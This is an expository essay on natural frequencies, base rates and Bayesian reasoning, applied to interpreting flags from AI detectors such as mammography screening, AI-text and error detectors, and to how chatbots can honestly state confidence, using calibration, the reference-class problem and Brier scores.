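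Other experiments have found that working memory and a habit of checking one's first answer also predict success with natural frequencies. Supporters of the nested-sets account take this as evidence that people have to analyse the groups deliberately. Brase replies that these abilities help people turn a written problem into a form the mind can reason about easily. The correlations fit both explanations, but are harder to reconcile with a mechanism that works on counts automatically, since such a mechanism should help nearly everyone who sees counts.

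Reviewers disagree about which account is better supported. *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science* (2015), which Brase co-wrote, concludes that the ecological account clearly is. But the evidence from chances and realistic symbols gives little sign that counts have a special advantage once the groups and the amount of arithmetic are the same. The nested-sets account also doesn't fully explain the results, because many people still fail when the groups are clearly shown.

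### Strategies and expertise

Fenwick and colleagues think both sides have focused too much on the format and too little on the people who solve the problems. They treat each way of solving a problem as a learnable tool, including Bayes' rule, trees of counts, mental pictures of nested groups, causal explanations and ways of making sense of a difficult text. Natural frequencies make some of these tools easier for beginners to use, but a person with the right training may need no help with percentages.

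People seem to use several methods to solve problems stated in probabilities. Woike and colleagues analysed more than 10,000 answers to such problems and could explain about 64% of them with six rules. One was Bayes' rule, and the others were errors such as reporting only the base rate. We can't always tell from the final answer which rule someone used, because two different calculations can give the same number.

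Training studies support the view that success depends on what people have learned. In Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's course, students who learned Bayes' rule had forgotten most of it after five weeks, but when they could earn a reward for remembering, about 70% of their answers were still right, though some had deliberately practised beforehand. In Kim and colleagues' study of South Korean medical students, training with the formula and training with natural-frequency trees each led to about 86% right answers. Natural frequencies worked better for beginners, but students who already knew the formula often did as well or better with it. This fits Weber and colleagues' finding that people stay with the method they know.

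The expertise account explains these differences more easily than either of its rivals, but it is still a research programme. It doesn't yet predict which tool a given person will use, and with so many tools available it could fit almost any result. Fenwick and colleagues propose testing it by comparing experts with beginners, using think-aloud reports or eye tracking.

### What the dispute changes for a designer

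If counts were inherently easier to process than percentages, a chatbot should say "right 8 times out of 10" rather than "80% sure". The nested-sets account gives no reason to prefer either format, because a single statement of confidence contains no nested groups. The health studies are consistent with this account, since the two formats made much the same impression in them.

A warning from a fraud detector does involve nested groups, and the designer has several good ways to present them. Natural frequencies are the best tested. A diagram could also work if it shows the groups the user needs to compare, without making them multiply percentages along its branches. Percentages in plain text may do nearly as well if the designer does the multiplication first, as Hoffrage and Gigerenzer found with medical students. For a detector with the same rates as the earlier disease test, the designer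 could write that 0.8% of all transfers are fraudulent and flagged, while 9.5% are honest and flagged.

Whatever the format, each number should appear next to the group it describes, and the text should say whether one group is included in another or is additional to it. Staff who handle warnings every day could also learn a method, and those who already calculate confidently with percentages may gain little from switching to counts.

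Sirota and colleagues think the simplest solution for the general public is to state the posterior probability and explain how it was reached. Even on the most successful of their reworded problems, 72% of people gave the wrong answer.

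## Reading the warnings of an AI detector when the target is rare

Natural frequencies suit AI systems that search for something rare, such as a cancer on a scan, an essay written by a chatbot or a serious error in another model's answer. When the system flags a case, a reviewer has to judge how likely the flag is to be right. That probability depends on the base rate, as it does with a medical test.

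### One detector at three base rates

Suppose a company runs a detector on 100,000 chatbot answers, of which 100 are seriously wrong. The detector flags 90 of those 100, a hit rate of 90%. It also flags 1,998 of the other 99,900, a false alarm rate of 2%. A reviewer therefore receives 2,088 flagged answers, of which only 90, about 4%, are seriously wrong.

If the chatbot makes more mistakes, the same detector's flags are right more often:

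| Seriously wrong answers in 100,000 | Wrong answers flagged | Other answers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,800 | 83% |

Bayes' rule shows why when it is written in odds, which here means the number of wrong answers divided by the number of others:

odds among flagged answers = odds among all answers × (hit rate / false alarm rate)

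= (100 / 99,900) × (0.90 / 0.02) = 0.045

The flagged answers therefore include 45 with serious errors for every 1,000 without. A flag from this detector always multiplies the odds of a serious error by 45, but if such errors are rare enough, the odds are still low.

A flag that is right 4% of the time can still be useful. A reviewer who checks all 2,088 flagged answers will find 90 of the 100 serious errors, while 2,088 answers picked at random would contain about two such errors.

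### Why "90% accurate" misleads

A vendor might call this detector "90% accurate" because it catches 90% of serious errors. A reviewer could easily take that to mean that 90% of flags are right, when only 4% are. Strictly, accuracy is the share of all cases that a detector classifies correctly, which here is 98%. But a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate, so accuracy is not very informative when the target is rare.

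A score for a single case can mislead in the same way. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) discusses a detector that labels a student's essay "98% AI-generated". The number might be the probability that AI wrote the essay, the share of sentences that look machine-written, or a raw score rescaled to look like a percentage. Even if it is a probability, it holds only for the base rate that the developer assumed. A detector calibrated on equal numbers of human and AI essays will give probabilities that are too high for a class in which few students use AI.

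The AUC doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't depend on how common the target is. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, imagine a conference that checks 20,000 papers for forbidden uses of AI, with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1%. If 5% of the papers broke the rules, the detector would flag 800 of them, along with 190 papers that followed the rules. If only 1% did, it would flag 160 that broke the rules and 198 that followed them, so most of the flagged papers would be innocent.

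### Screening mammograms

Breast screening offers real examples because cancer is rare among women who attend and further tests can show whether a flag was right. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) added a program called Transpara to the usual two radiologists in Germany. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's system on old scans from five British screening services. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a program called ProFound AI on Swiss scans from three makes of machine, two of which appear below. Some counts are rounded because they come from published percentages.

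| System and setting | Scans | Cancers | Cancers flagged | Other scans flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transpara, Germany | 15,356 | 115 | 102 | 1,121 | 8% |
| Google's system, Britain | 115,973 | 2,001 | about 1,080 | about 6,500 | 14% |
| ProFound AI, Siemens machine | 11,773 | 74 | 67 | about 2,700 | 2% |
| ProFound AI, Philips machine | 5,764 | 35 | 23 | about 265 | 8% |

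The German result is remarkably close to the textbook mammogram problem, in which 7.8% of women who test positive have cancer.

Google's system had a hit rate of 54% and Transpara had one of 89%, but the studies counted cancers differently. Kelly's group included cancers that doctors found up to 39 months after the scan, many of which the radiologists had also missed. When only cancers found at the original screening were counted, the hit rate of Google's system was 91%. About 11% of its flags were right by that narrower definition, compared with 14% by the broader one. A reviewer needs to know what counted as a hit before comparing two detectors.

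The Swiss results show that the chance of a flag being right can differ between machines even when the base rate does not. About 0.6% of the scans from each machine came from women with cancer. Yet the same program with the same threshold flagged 23.5% of the Siemens scans and 5% of the Philips scans. A flag on a Philips scan was more likely to be right, but the program missed 12 of the 35 cancers on those scans, compared with 7 of the 74 on Siemens scans.

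These figures describe the AI's own flags, but published results often describe what AI and radiologists decide together. In the German study, radiologists reviewed the 1,223 scans that Transpara had flagged and called back 424 of the women, including all 102 with cancer. The share with cancer was therefore 8% among the women flagged and 24% among those called back. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that the share of recalled women who had cancer in AI-supported screening was 33.6% in Denmark, 28.3% in a Swedish trial and 17.9% in a German study. Anyone who applied those figures to a flag from the AI alone would overestimate the chance of cancer.

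The timing of an alert also matters. In the last of those studies, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), an alert appeared only after a radiologist had judged a scan to be normal, and only if the AI had rated it highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, so at least 9% of the alerts were right.

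### Essays and research abstracts

The base rate for AI-written text has risen sharply in a few years. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran the detector GPTZero on applications to an American master's program. In the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect, it flagged at least one essay from about 8 of every 1,000 applicants, and almost all of those flags must have been wrong. In 2025 it flagged 560 of every 1,000. If the false alarm rate stayed the same, no more than 8 of those 560 flags were wrong, so at least 98% were right.

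That false alarm rate applies only to the strict setting the researchers chose, which required a high-confidence verdict of "AI written". When they also counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted any level of confidence, GPTZero flagged 47 to 68 of every 1,000 applicants in the years before ChatGPT. The rates for single essays were lower, because each applicant submitted several and any one could trigger a false alarm.

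Even if a detector makes no false alarms in a test, many of its flags may be wrong when AI text is rare. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on 495 passages that people had written before 2022. GPTZero and Pangram flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 19. But a detector with a false alarm rate of 0.6% would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 495 passages. Suppose a school used such a detector on 10,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100. Even if it caught all 100, it would also flag about 59 human essays, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong. At Originality.ai's measured rate, there would be about 380 false alarms. Free tools can be far worse. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text.

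False alarm rates measured on old text may not hold for new text. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested leading language models as detectors and found that they almost never flagged human documents, but flagged newer ones more often. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero flagged no research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but flagged 14.9% and 8.9% of those from 2023 to 2025. We can't tell how many of the later flags were wrong, because some researchers may have used AI.

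It may also be unclear what counts as a correct flag. When researchers had AI lightly edit the older abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia point out that some conferences allow authors to use AI for this kind of editing. A flag that correctly detects AI use could still mislead readers into thinking that someone had broken a rule.

### Experiments on reading warnings

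Two experiments come close to this setting, though neither asked people to review an AI system's flags. In *Do Different Mental Models Influence Cybersecurity Behavior?*, Brase, Vasserman and Hsu (2017) gave 274 students a problem about a warning sign. In one version, 2 of every 100 websites were unsafe and both triggered a security warning, as did 8 of the 98 safe ones. The other three versions used the same numbers for illness, assault or credit card fraud. Across all four, 21.7% of students given natural frequencies found the right answer, 2 in 10, compared with 7.4% of those given percentages. Of those given percentages, 24.3% answered with the base rate of 2%, which leaves out the warning.

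In a second experiment, with 234 students, the advantage of natural frequencies disappeared. In this experiment, 1% of websites were unsafe and 1% of safe sites also triggered a warning, so about half of all warnings were right. The share of correct answers was 14.6% with percentages and 14.5% with natural frequencies. The first experiment had matched the question to the format, but this one asked everyone for "the likelihood" that a warning was right. Brase and colleagues had expected this change to reduce the benefit of natural frequencies, and the result fits the earlier evidence that counts help less when the question asks for a probability. Some students answered in words, such as "not likely", which the researchers marked as wrong.

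Better understanding didn't change what students said they would do. In both experiments, they rated how likely they were to heed or ignore the warning, and their ratings were similar for the two formats.

Reviewers could also learn to work out the counts themselves. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, taught 43 trainees at a Canadian military school to draw natural-frequency trees. Before and after the lesson, they solved problems about a population divided equally between groups A and B. For example, if 42% of group A and 2% of group B smoke, a smoker has a 95% chance of belonging to A and a 5% chance of belonging to B. Someone who mistakes the smoking rates for these chances will answer 42% and 2%, which can't be right because the two chances must add up to 100%. The trainees' answers added up to 91% on average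 before the lesson and 99% after it.

This result is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and Mandel tested the trainees immediately after the lesson. In every problem, the two groups were the same size, so trainees could ignore the base rate and still answer correctly. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the lesson would help analysts interpret warnings about something rare.

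### When the base rate is unknown or changing

Many organizations don't know the base rate for their own cases. In principle, they can estimate it from the share of cases that the detector flags:

base rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (hit rate − false alarm rate)

For the 2,088 flags in the first example, this gives a base rate of (2.088% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), or 0.1%. But if the false alarm rate were really 1.9% instead of 2%, the estimate would be 0.2%. When the target is rare, nearly all flags are false alarms, so a tiny error in the false alarm rate can double the estimate.

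Checking a random sample of recent flags is usually better, because it directly measures how often they are right. If reviewers checked 200 flagged answers and found nine serious errors, they could estimate that 4.5% of flags are right, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 8%. Missed errors are much harder to count. In the first example, only 10 of the 97,912 unflagged answers are seriously wrong, so a random check of 1,000 would probably find none.

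Organizations also have to repeat these checks, because a detector may behave differently in use than in testing. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system at two London screening services without letting it affect patients' care. They had set its threshold using scans from 2016, but in 2023 it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, well above their target. After about two weeks they changed the threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. That change would have made any earlier figure for how often a flag was right out of date.

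### What a notice to a reviewer should contain

A notice should do the calculation for the reviewer. Mandel and Navarrete (2015), in *Improving Bayesian Reasoning*, describe similar advice for doctors, who should tell patients what a positive result means for people like them and leave them free to weigh their options. For the answer detector, the notice might read:

> This answer may contain a serious error. About 4 of every 100 answers this detector flags are seriously wrong. This figure comes from 2,000 flagged answers in English that our staff checked in October. It may not hold for other languages.

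The notice includes what the flag is about, how often such flags are right and where the figure comes from. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia likewise want a detector's report to include a probability and its limits, for example that the figure is unreliable for texts under 300 words. They would also allow a result of too little evidence for a verdict.

Reviewers should be able to see the full counts below the notice. Of 100,000 answers, 100 are seriously wrong, and the detector flags 90 of those and 1,998 of the others. With these counts, reviewers can check the assumptions behind the 4% and notice when errors have become more common. The counts also show that the detector misses 10 of every 100 serious errors, so an answer without a flag may still be seriously wrong. If nobody knows the base rate, the notice can give two cases, such as "4 of every 100 flags are right if 0.1% of answers are seriously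 wrong, and 31 of every 100 if 1% are".

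## What "8 out of 10" counts when a model answers one question

A detector's warning belongs to an obvious group, the other cases the detector has flagged, but a chatbot's answer to one question belongs to many groups. The reader can't tell from "right 8 times out of 10" or "80% sure" which group is meant. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the group the reference-class problem, and weather forecasters faced it long before it arose for chatbots.

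### What people think a 30% chance of rain means

In a 2005 study, Gigerenzer and colleagues asked 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens whether "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means rain for 30% of the time, in 30% of the region, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. About two thirds of the New Yorkers chose "30% of days", which is what forecasters mean. People in the four European cities preferred "30% of the time" and rated "30% of days" the least appropriate.

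When people explained the forecast in their own words, they named still more things that the number might count. Several thought that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain, and a woman in Berlin said that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black. Others restated the forecast as "a 3 in 10 chance", which is no clearer than the percentage. Turning a percentage into a count prompts the question "10 what?", but someone still has to specify what is being counted.

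How many people misinterpret a forecast depends on the interpretations they are offered. In a 1980 study, mostly of college students in Oregon, only 3% thought the percentage referred to time and 3% to area, but 56% thought the forecast meant rain somewhere in the area, when it meant rain at any one point. The mistakes may do little harm. New Yorkers and Europeans who thought the percentage referred to days would take an umbrella at a 56% chance of rain on average, compared with 54% for those who chose time and 51% for those who chose region.

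Other misreadings matter more. Gigerenzer's group describes a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac carried a 30% to 50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every 10 patients had one. Many of his patients thought that something would go wrong in 30% to 50% of their sexual encounters, and they seemed less anxious once he gave the risk as a number of patients instead. Similarly, a chatbot user who sees "80% sure" below a long answer might wrongly think that four of the answer's five claims are right, or that 80% of the sources agree.

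### Four groups for one answer

Suppose a pharmacist asks a chatbot for a child's dose of a drug, and the chatbot answers with 80% confidence. Its developer has checked 1,000 earlier answers that the model gave at this confidence, and has also asked the pharmacist's question ten times. The developer could count any of these:

| Group | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All answers given at 80% confidence | 800 of 1,000 right | 80% |
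| Those about drug doses | 60 of 100 right | 60% |
| Those about children's doses, the test cases most like this one | 9 of 20 right | 45% |
| Repeated answers to this question | 10 of 10 the same | 100% |

Every row is a correct count. The model is calibrated at this confidence level, because calibration in the usual sense concerns only the first row. The 900 answers on other subjects, 740 of them right, make up for the poor ones on doses, but that doesn't help a pharmacist who asks only about doses.

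Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, argue that users want to know how often the model is right on similar questions. They give a small example with four answers, all at 80% confidence, whose real chances of being right are 60%, 70%, 90% and 100%. The average is 80%, so the model is calibrated. But if the first two answers are on one topic and the last two on another, the right figures for the topics are 65% and 95%. They therefore want calibration to hold within each group s:

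P(correct | stated confidence = p, group = s) = p

The method turns each question and answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups texts with similar numbers. Within each group, it replaces the model's stated confidence with the share of answers at about that confidence that were right. On five sets of test questions, this improved calibration within groups by roughly 10% to 40%. But similarly worded questions can differ in difficulty. For example, a model may be good at only one of two similar questions, one about an adult's dose and the other about a child's.

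Gaps between groups also turn up in real systems. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, for models that sort requests by type. One model's error on Portuguese requests was 4.5 percentage points overall but 31 points on requests about dates and times. Some of the difference may be noise, because the audit divided answers into 15 confidence levels and included groups with as few as 30 requests, an average of two per level.

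### How narrow the group should be

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who named the problem in 1949, made it a rule to use the narrowest group for which suitable statistics exist, as *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* explains. For the pharmacist, that group seems to be children's doses.

But the narrowest group also has the fewest cases. With 9 right answers out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate runs from about 23% to 68%. For all drug doses it runs from 50% to 70%, and for all 1,000 answers from 77% to 82%. Broader groups give estimates that are more precise but less relevant to the pharmacist's question. On these figures, "60 of 100 answers about drug doses" is a reasonable compromise, as long as the developer adds that the model may do worse on children's doses.

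Reichenbach's rule also fails when two narrow groups overlap. The pharmacist's question might be about both a child's dose and an antibiotic, and the model could be right on 45% of questions about children's doses and 75% of questions about antibiotics. If the developer has too few questions about children's antibiotics, the rule doesn't determine which figure to use. Doctors have the same problem. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) reviews evidence that valid methods of predicting disease can give one patient very different risks, because each method sorts patients by different risk factors.

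Ideally, the developer would find a group that no further detail could split into parts with different success rates. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* notes that nobody can find such a group, or confirm that they have found one, with a finite amount of data. Calibration within topics is useful, but it still gives a probability for a group, although a narrower one. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) makes the same point about people's risk scores.

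### Why repeating the question doesn't measure correctness

Asking the same question repeatedly seems to avoid the problem, because every case in the group is then the same. If a chatbot gives the same dose in 8 of 10 attempts, "8 out of 10" is a real count, and the developer can get it without knowing the right answer.

A language model generates its words partly at random, so asking it the same question repeatedly shows how much more likely it is to give one answer than the others. But the answers all come from the same training, so they are not independent evidence of what is true. If the model learned something false in training, it will usually repeat the error when asked again.

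*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compares how often a model repeats an answer with how often that answer is right. It uses runs by 53 people on a graduate computer science course, who drew 50 answers to each question from GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those. So when this model gave the same answer at least 8 times in 10, the answer was right about 5 times in 10. Part of the agreement came from the model's preference for certain positions in the list of options.

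GPT-4.1 is an old model and the questions were unusually hard, but the problem persists in newer models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched this reasoning on and off in two sizes of Qwen3. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, two wrong answers from the smaller model matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without it. For the larger model, the figures were 49% and 30%. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so users were better off overall, but the remaining errors were harder to spot by asking again.

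The same thing happens with ordinary facts, such as where ambulances originated. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), a DeepSeek model and Claude Sonnet answered trivia questions and then generated three more answers to each. All three extra answers supported the original answer in four of the DeepSeek model's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet's eight.

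In Ding's data, answers with more agreement were still right more often for every model and every way of asking, though the link was weak. To use this link, a developer has to check how often answers with a given level of agreement are right, and report that figure. The group is then a set of different questions on which the model's answers agreed equally often, which is a version of the first row of the table.

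### How the skin-cancer study built its count

*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) is one of the few studies to express an AI system's confidence in a single case as a count and test that format on users. The system classified a photographed mole as benign or cancerous. Some participants saw its confidence as a number, such as 72. Others read that, of 100 samples like this one, the AI would classify 72 as benign, and 51 of those 72 would actually be benign.

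At first sight this is just a longer way of saying that 72 of 100 such calls are right. The derivation in the paper's appendix shows that it isn't. Cao and colleagues start with n images that all get the same score q, here 100 images with a 72% chance of being benign. They then assume that the AI calls n × q of them benign and is right about n × q × q. That gives 72 and 51.84, which the display cuts to 51. Filling in the rest of their table for this case gives:

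| | Really benign | Really cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI says benign | 51.84 | 20.16 | 72 |
| AI says cancer | 20.16 | 7.84 | 28 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

If all 100 images have a 72% chance of being benign, a system that picks the more likely label will call them all benign, getting 72 right and missing 28 cancers. The table's last column wrongly describes a system that labels images at random, choosing "benign" 72% of the time whatever the image shows. That system would get only about 60 of 100 right (51.84 + 7.84).

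Readers who divide 51 by 72 get 71%, which is close to the correct 72%. But those who compare 51 with the 100 at the start of the sentence will think the AI is little better than a coin toss. The display also exaggerates differences in confidence because it multiplies the confidence by itself, so the last number would be 90 at 95% confidence and 36 at 60%. Cao and colleagues found that users' willingness to switch to the AI's answer followed its confidence only with this display. But the display changed both the numbers and the format, so the result can't be attributed to counts alone.

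The phrase "samples like this" is also a problem, because users would probably take it to mean moles that look similar. The number was derived for images with the same score, which may look nothing alike, and nobody had counted 100 of them. The researchers compared several methods of correcting the AI's confidence on a test set of 50 images, 10 of them cancers, and used the one they judged best on those same images. A more accurate display would have been "Of every 100 images that the AI calls benign with this confidence, we expect about 72 to be benign and 28 to be cancer."

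The first split in the original display, of 100 into 72 and 28, never happens, although the display also looks like a natural frequency because 51 is part of 72 and 72 is part of 100.

### "4 of 5" and "160 of 200"

Once a developer has chosen a group, the count can also show how much evidence there is. "4 of 5" and "160 of 200" are both 80%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 28% to 99% with five cases and 74% to 85% with 200.

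Scott Ferson, a risk analyst at the University of Liverpool, has proposed using this property deliberately. In Ferson (2019), *Communicating probability with natural frequencies and the equivalent binomial count*, an analyst starts with a calculated risk expressed as a range of probabilities because it is uncertain. The analyst then looks for a k and an n such that seeing k events in n trials would leave about the same uncertainty, and reports the risk as "k out of n". The fraction k/n gives the size of the risk, and a small n indicates that the figure is very uncertain.

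The method is meant for risks that nobody can count directly. Ferson's example is a pressure tank whose failure depends on six parts. Their test records range from no failures in 2,000 trials to 1 in 150. Combining the six gives an uncertain risk for the whole system, which a single count can summarize. A chatbot developer who combines token probabilities, agreement and the record on a topic is in a similar position.

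To test whether people notice the size of n, Ferson's team showed more than 300 online workers pairs of sunglasses with customer ratings. The workers preferred a pair that 66 out of 198 customers had rated excellent to one with 2 out of 6, although both are a third. They also preferred "50 out of 100" to "50%", and "50%" to "2 out of 4". Ferson concludes that people understand these counts. However, the slides show which option workers preferred in each comparison but not by how much, and choosing between sunglasses is easier than deciding how far to trust one answer.

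Ferson calls any "k out of n" a natural frequency, but these are simple frequencies, so his results are not evidence about the advantage of nested counts.

For chatbots, the idea has two drawbacks. Different denominators make answers harder to compare, and users can mistake an equivalent count for a real one. A user who reads "right in 4 of 5 similar cases" will assume someone checked five cases. Giving the percentage and the real number of checks separately is safer, as in "80% right, based on 200 checked answers". If there were no checks, the developer can give a range, such as "somewhere between 30% and 95%".

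### Events that happen only once

Some questions seem to have no group to count. A chatbot may give a 70% chance that a government will fall this year, but this year will happen only once. Philosophers and statisticians have long disagreed about whether such a figure means anything. According to Fox and Ulkumen (2011), frequentists treat probability as a stable long-run frequency. On a strict version of this view, a one-off event has no probability, because the government will either fall or survive. Bayesians treat probability as a degree of belief, which someone can have about any event, repeatable or not.

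The Bayesian view fits the wording "70% sure". The meteorologist Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler defined rain forecasts this way in 1971. To them, a 30% chance of rain meant the forecaster would be equally happy with three dollars for certain or ten dollars if it rained. They said the forecast was about one unique situation, not a collection of similar ones.

But Bayesians can't ignore reference classes. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that every account of probability that can guide decisions has some form of the problem. A chatbot can give any probability for a claim about the government, but the figure is worth acting on only if it reflects how similar governments have fared, and governments can be similar in many ways. Hájek's solution is to treat every probability as conditional. John Smith has a chance of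 living to 61 only given some description of him, such as that he is an Englishman of 50 with tuberculosis. Hájek concedes that this doesn't tell us which description to act on.

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, goes further and argues that even a full description doesn't determine a single probability, since two mortality tables can give different figures for the same kind of person. He treats every probability as the output of a method that simplifies a situation and makes a prediction from it. He discusses the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, a figure presumably based on data from women with the same genetic mutation. He thinks she could rightly call it her own risk, as long as she understood that another sound method might have given a different figure.

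These views suggest two ways of connecting a single case with a group, which *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) calls "group to individual" and "individual to group". In the first, an insurer who wants to know Alice's chance of dying this year finds a group of people like her and uses their death rate. In the second, a forecaster gives each person a probability, then checks these forecasts against what happened to many people. Language models mostly work in the second way. They produce a confidence for each answer, and someone groups the answers only to check the results.

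### Is a count honest when nothing repeats?

A count such as "Governments like this fall 7 times out of 10" is a claim about history. If nobody has counted those governments, the claim is made up, even if 70% is a sensible estimate. A percentage such as "70% sure" avoids this risk of dishonesty because it can be read as a degree of belief.

The usual reply is that the group can be the forecaster's own record. The government falls or survives only once, but the chatbot has given a 70% chance to many events, and someone can count how many of them happened. Gigerenzer's group recommended this approach for weather forecasts, suggesting the wording that it will rain "in 3 out of 10 times when meteorologists make this prediction". They note that even forecasters who think of each day as unique are judged on many days together. In *Calibration*, the philosopher van Fraassen (1983) also used frequencies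 to justify personal probabilities.

A good record is some evidence about a method's other forecasts, though it doesn't guarantee that the next one will be right. Höltgen shows that if a method overestimated by 20 percentage points on average across a large set of forecasts, at most about 0.4% of the possible samples of 500 forecasts would show an average error below 5 points. Someone who finds a small average error in 500 forecasts can therefore be fairly confident about the rest of that set. The argument works only if the 500 are typical of what comes next. A record on elections a month away is weak evidence about forecasts of governments a year from now, and a record from last year's model may not apply to its replacement.

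Records are also more useful to some readers than to others. An investor who acts on hundreds of forecasts can expect about 70% of the 70% forecasts to come true, but a patient who makes one serious decision has no series of outcomes to average over. Höltgen thinks past accuracy still gives the patient some reason to rely on the figure, but that more caution may be sensible when a decision is grave and won't be repeated.

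A model's track record makes a count honest only if the message mentions that record. "Of 400 forecasts that this model made at about 70%, 276 came true" is a fact about the model that a user can check, whereas "This will happen 7 times out of 10" sounds like a fact about the government. A chatbot with no record on similar questions should avoid counts and say "my rough guess is 70%, but nobody has tested me on questions like this".

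## Measuring whether readers have understood a model's confidence

A developer can choose the right group, count it honestly and still mislead people who misread the message. Calibration scores can't reveal such misreadings, because calculating them takes only the model's stated confidence and an answer key. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, compared the confidence that models stated with how often they were right. It found that the models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. If a chatbot replaced a well-calibrated "80%" with "likely", and its users took that to mean 65%, its calibration score would stay the same.

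To find out what users understood, researchers have to ask them. The most direct question is how likely they think the model's answer is to be right. Researchers can score these estimates in the same way as forecasts.

### The reader's error

The Brier score, which is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, works for readers as well as for models. Suppose that the answers a model gives at one level of confidence are right with frequency p, and that a reader's estimate is b. The reader's squared error is (1 − b)² when the answer is right and b² when it is wrong. On average, it is:

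p(1 − b)² + (1 − p)b² = p(1 − p) + (b − p)²

Both sides multiply out to p − 2pb + b². The term p(1 − p) is the error that remains even for a reader who knows p exactly, so no format can reduce it. The term (b − p)² is the extra error from misjudging p, which a better format can reduce.

Readers also differ from one another. If m is their average estimate, each reader's error is (b − m) + (m − p), the distance from the average reader plus the average reader's distance from the truth. Squaring this and averaging over all readers gives:

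average of (b − p)² = (m − p)² + variance of b

The cross term drops out because the distances from the average add up to zero.

Suppose a chatbot uses "likely" for answers that are right 80% of the time, and readers' estimates average 65% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Their expected squared error is 0.16 + 0.0225 + 0.0225 = 0.205. The first 0.0225 arises because the average estimate is too low, which the developer could correct by choosing a stronger word. The second arises because the word is ambiguous and readers interpret it differently. A stronger word would raise most people's estimates, but it wouldn't necessarily bring them closer together.

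A standard deviation of 15 points is realistic and may be low. Duan and colleagues drew on a 1982 study by Beyth-Marom in which the middle half of the values for "likely" ran from 55% to 85%. If the values followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 22 points, and the loss from ambiguity would be 0.05. Readers' estimates also vary when they are given percentages, because some people are careless or doubt the figure, so researchers have to measure the spread for every format.

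The formula assumes that readers can't tell which of the 80% answers are right. A reader who knows the subject may be able to, which would make their error smaller whatever the format. Steyvers and colleagues limited this problem in their multiple-choice experiments by using questions that most participants couldn't answer without help.

A reader's estimate also depends on both what they understood and what they believe. Someone who distrusts chatbots may understand "80%" and still put the chance at 60%. Mandel and Irwin asked people what probability the analyst had in mind, which tests understanding, while Steyvers's group asked how likely the answer was to be right, which also depends on belief. Asking both questions in one study can show whether readers misunderstood the message or didn't believe it.

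The difference matters most when the model is miscalibrated. If it writes "90%" for answers that are right 60% of the time, a reader who takes the figure at face value has understood it but will overestimate the model's accuracy by 30 percentage points. Researchers comparing formats should therefore use calibrated figures, so that a reader who takes the figure at face value also judges the accuracy correctly.

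### Why the error is squared

If researchers pay participants for good estimates, the payment rule has to reward honesty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if people can't expect a better score by reporting something other than what they believe. It is strictly proper if they should expect a worse score from any other report, as with the Brier score.

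A simpler rule would give people a score equal to the probability they gave to whatever turned out to be true, but this would reward exaggeration. A reader who believes an answer is 80% likely to be right can expect 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 points for reporting 80%, but 0.80 points for claiming to be certain.

The logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of that probability, is also strictly proper. But its penalty is infinite if a reader enters 0% for an answer that is right, so a single typing mistake could ruin a participant's average. The Brier score for one answer is never worse than 1, which makes it more practical for experiments with ordinary people.

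### From an estimate to a decision

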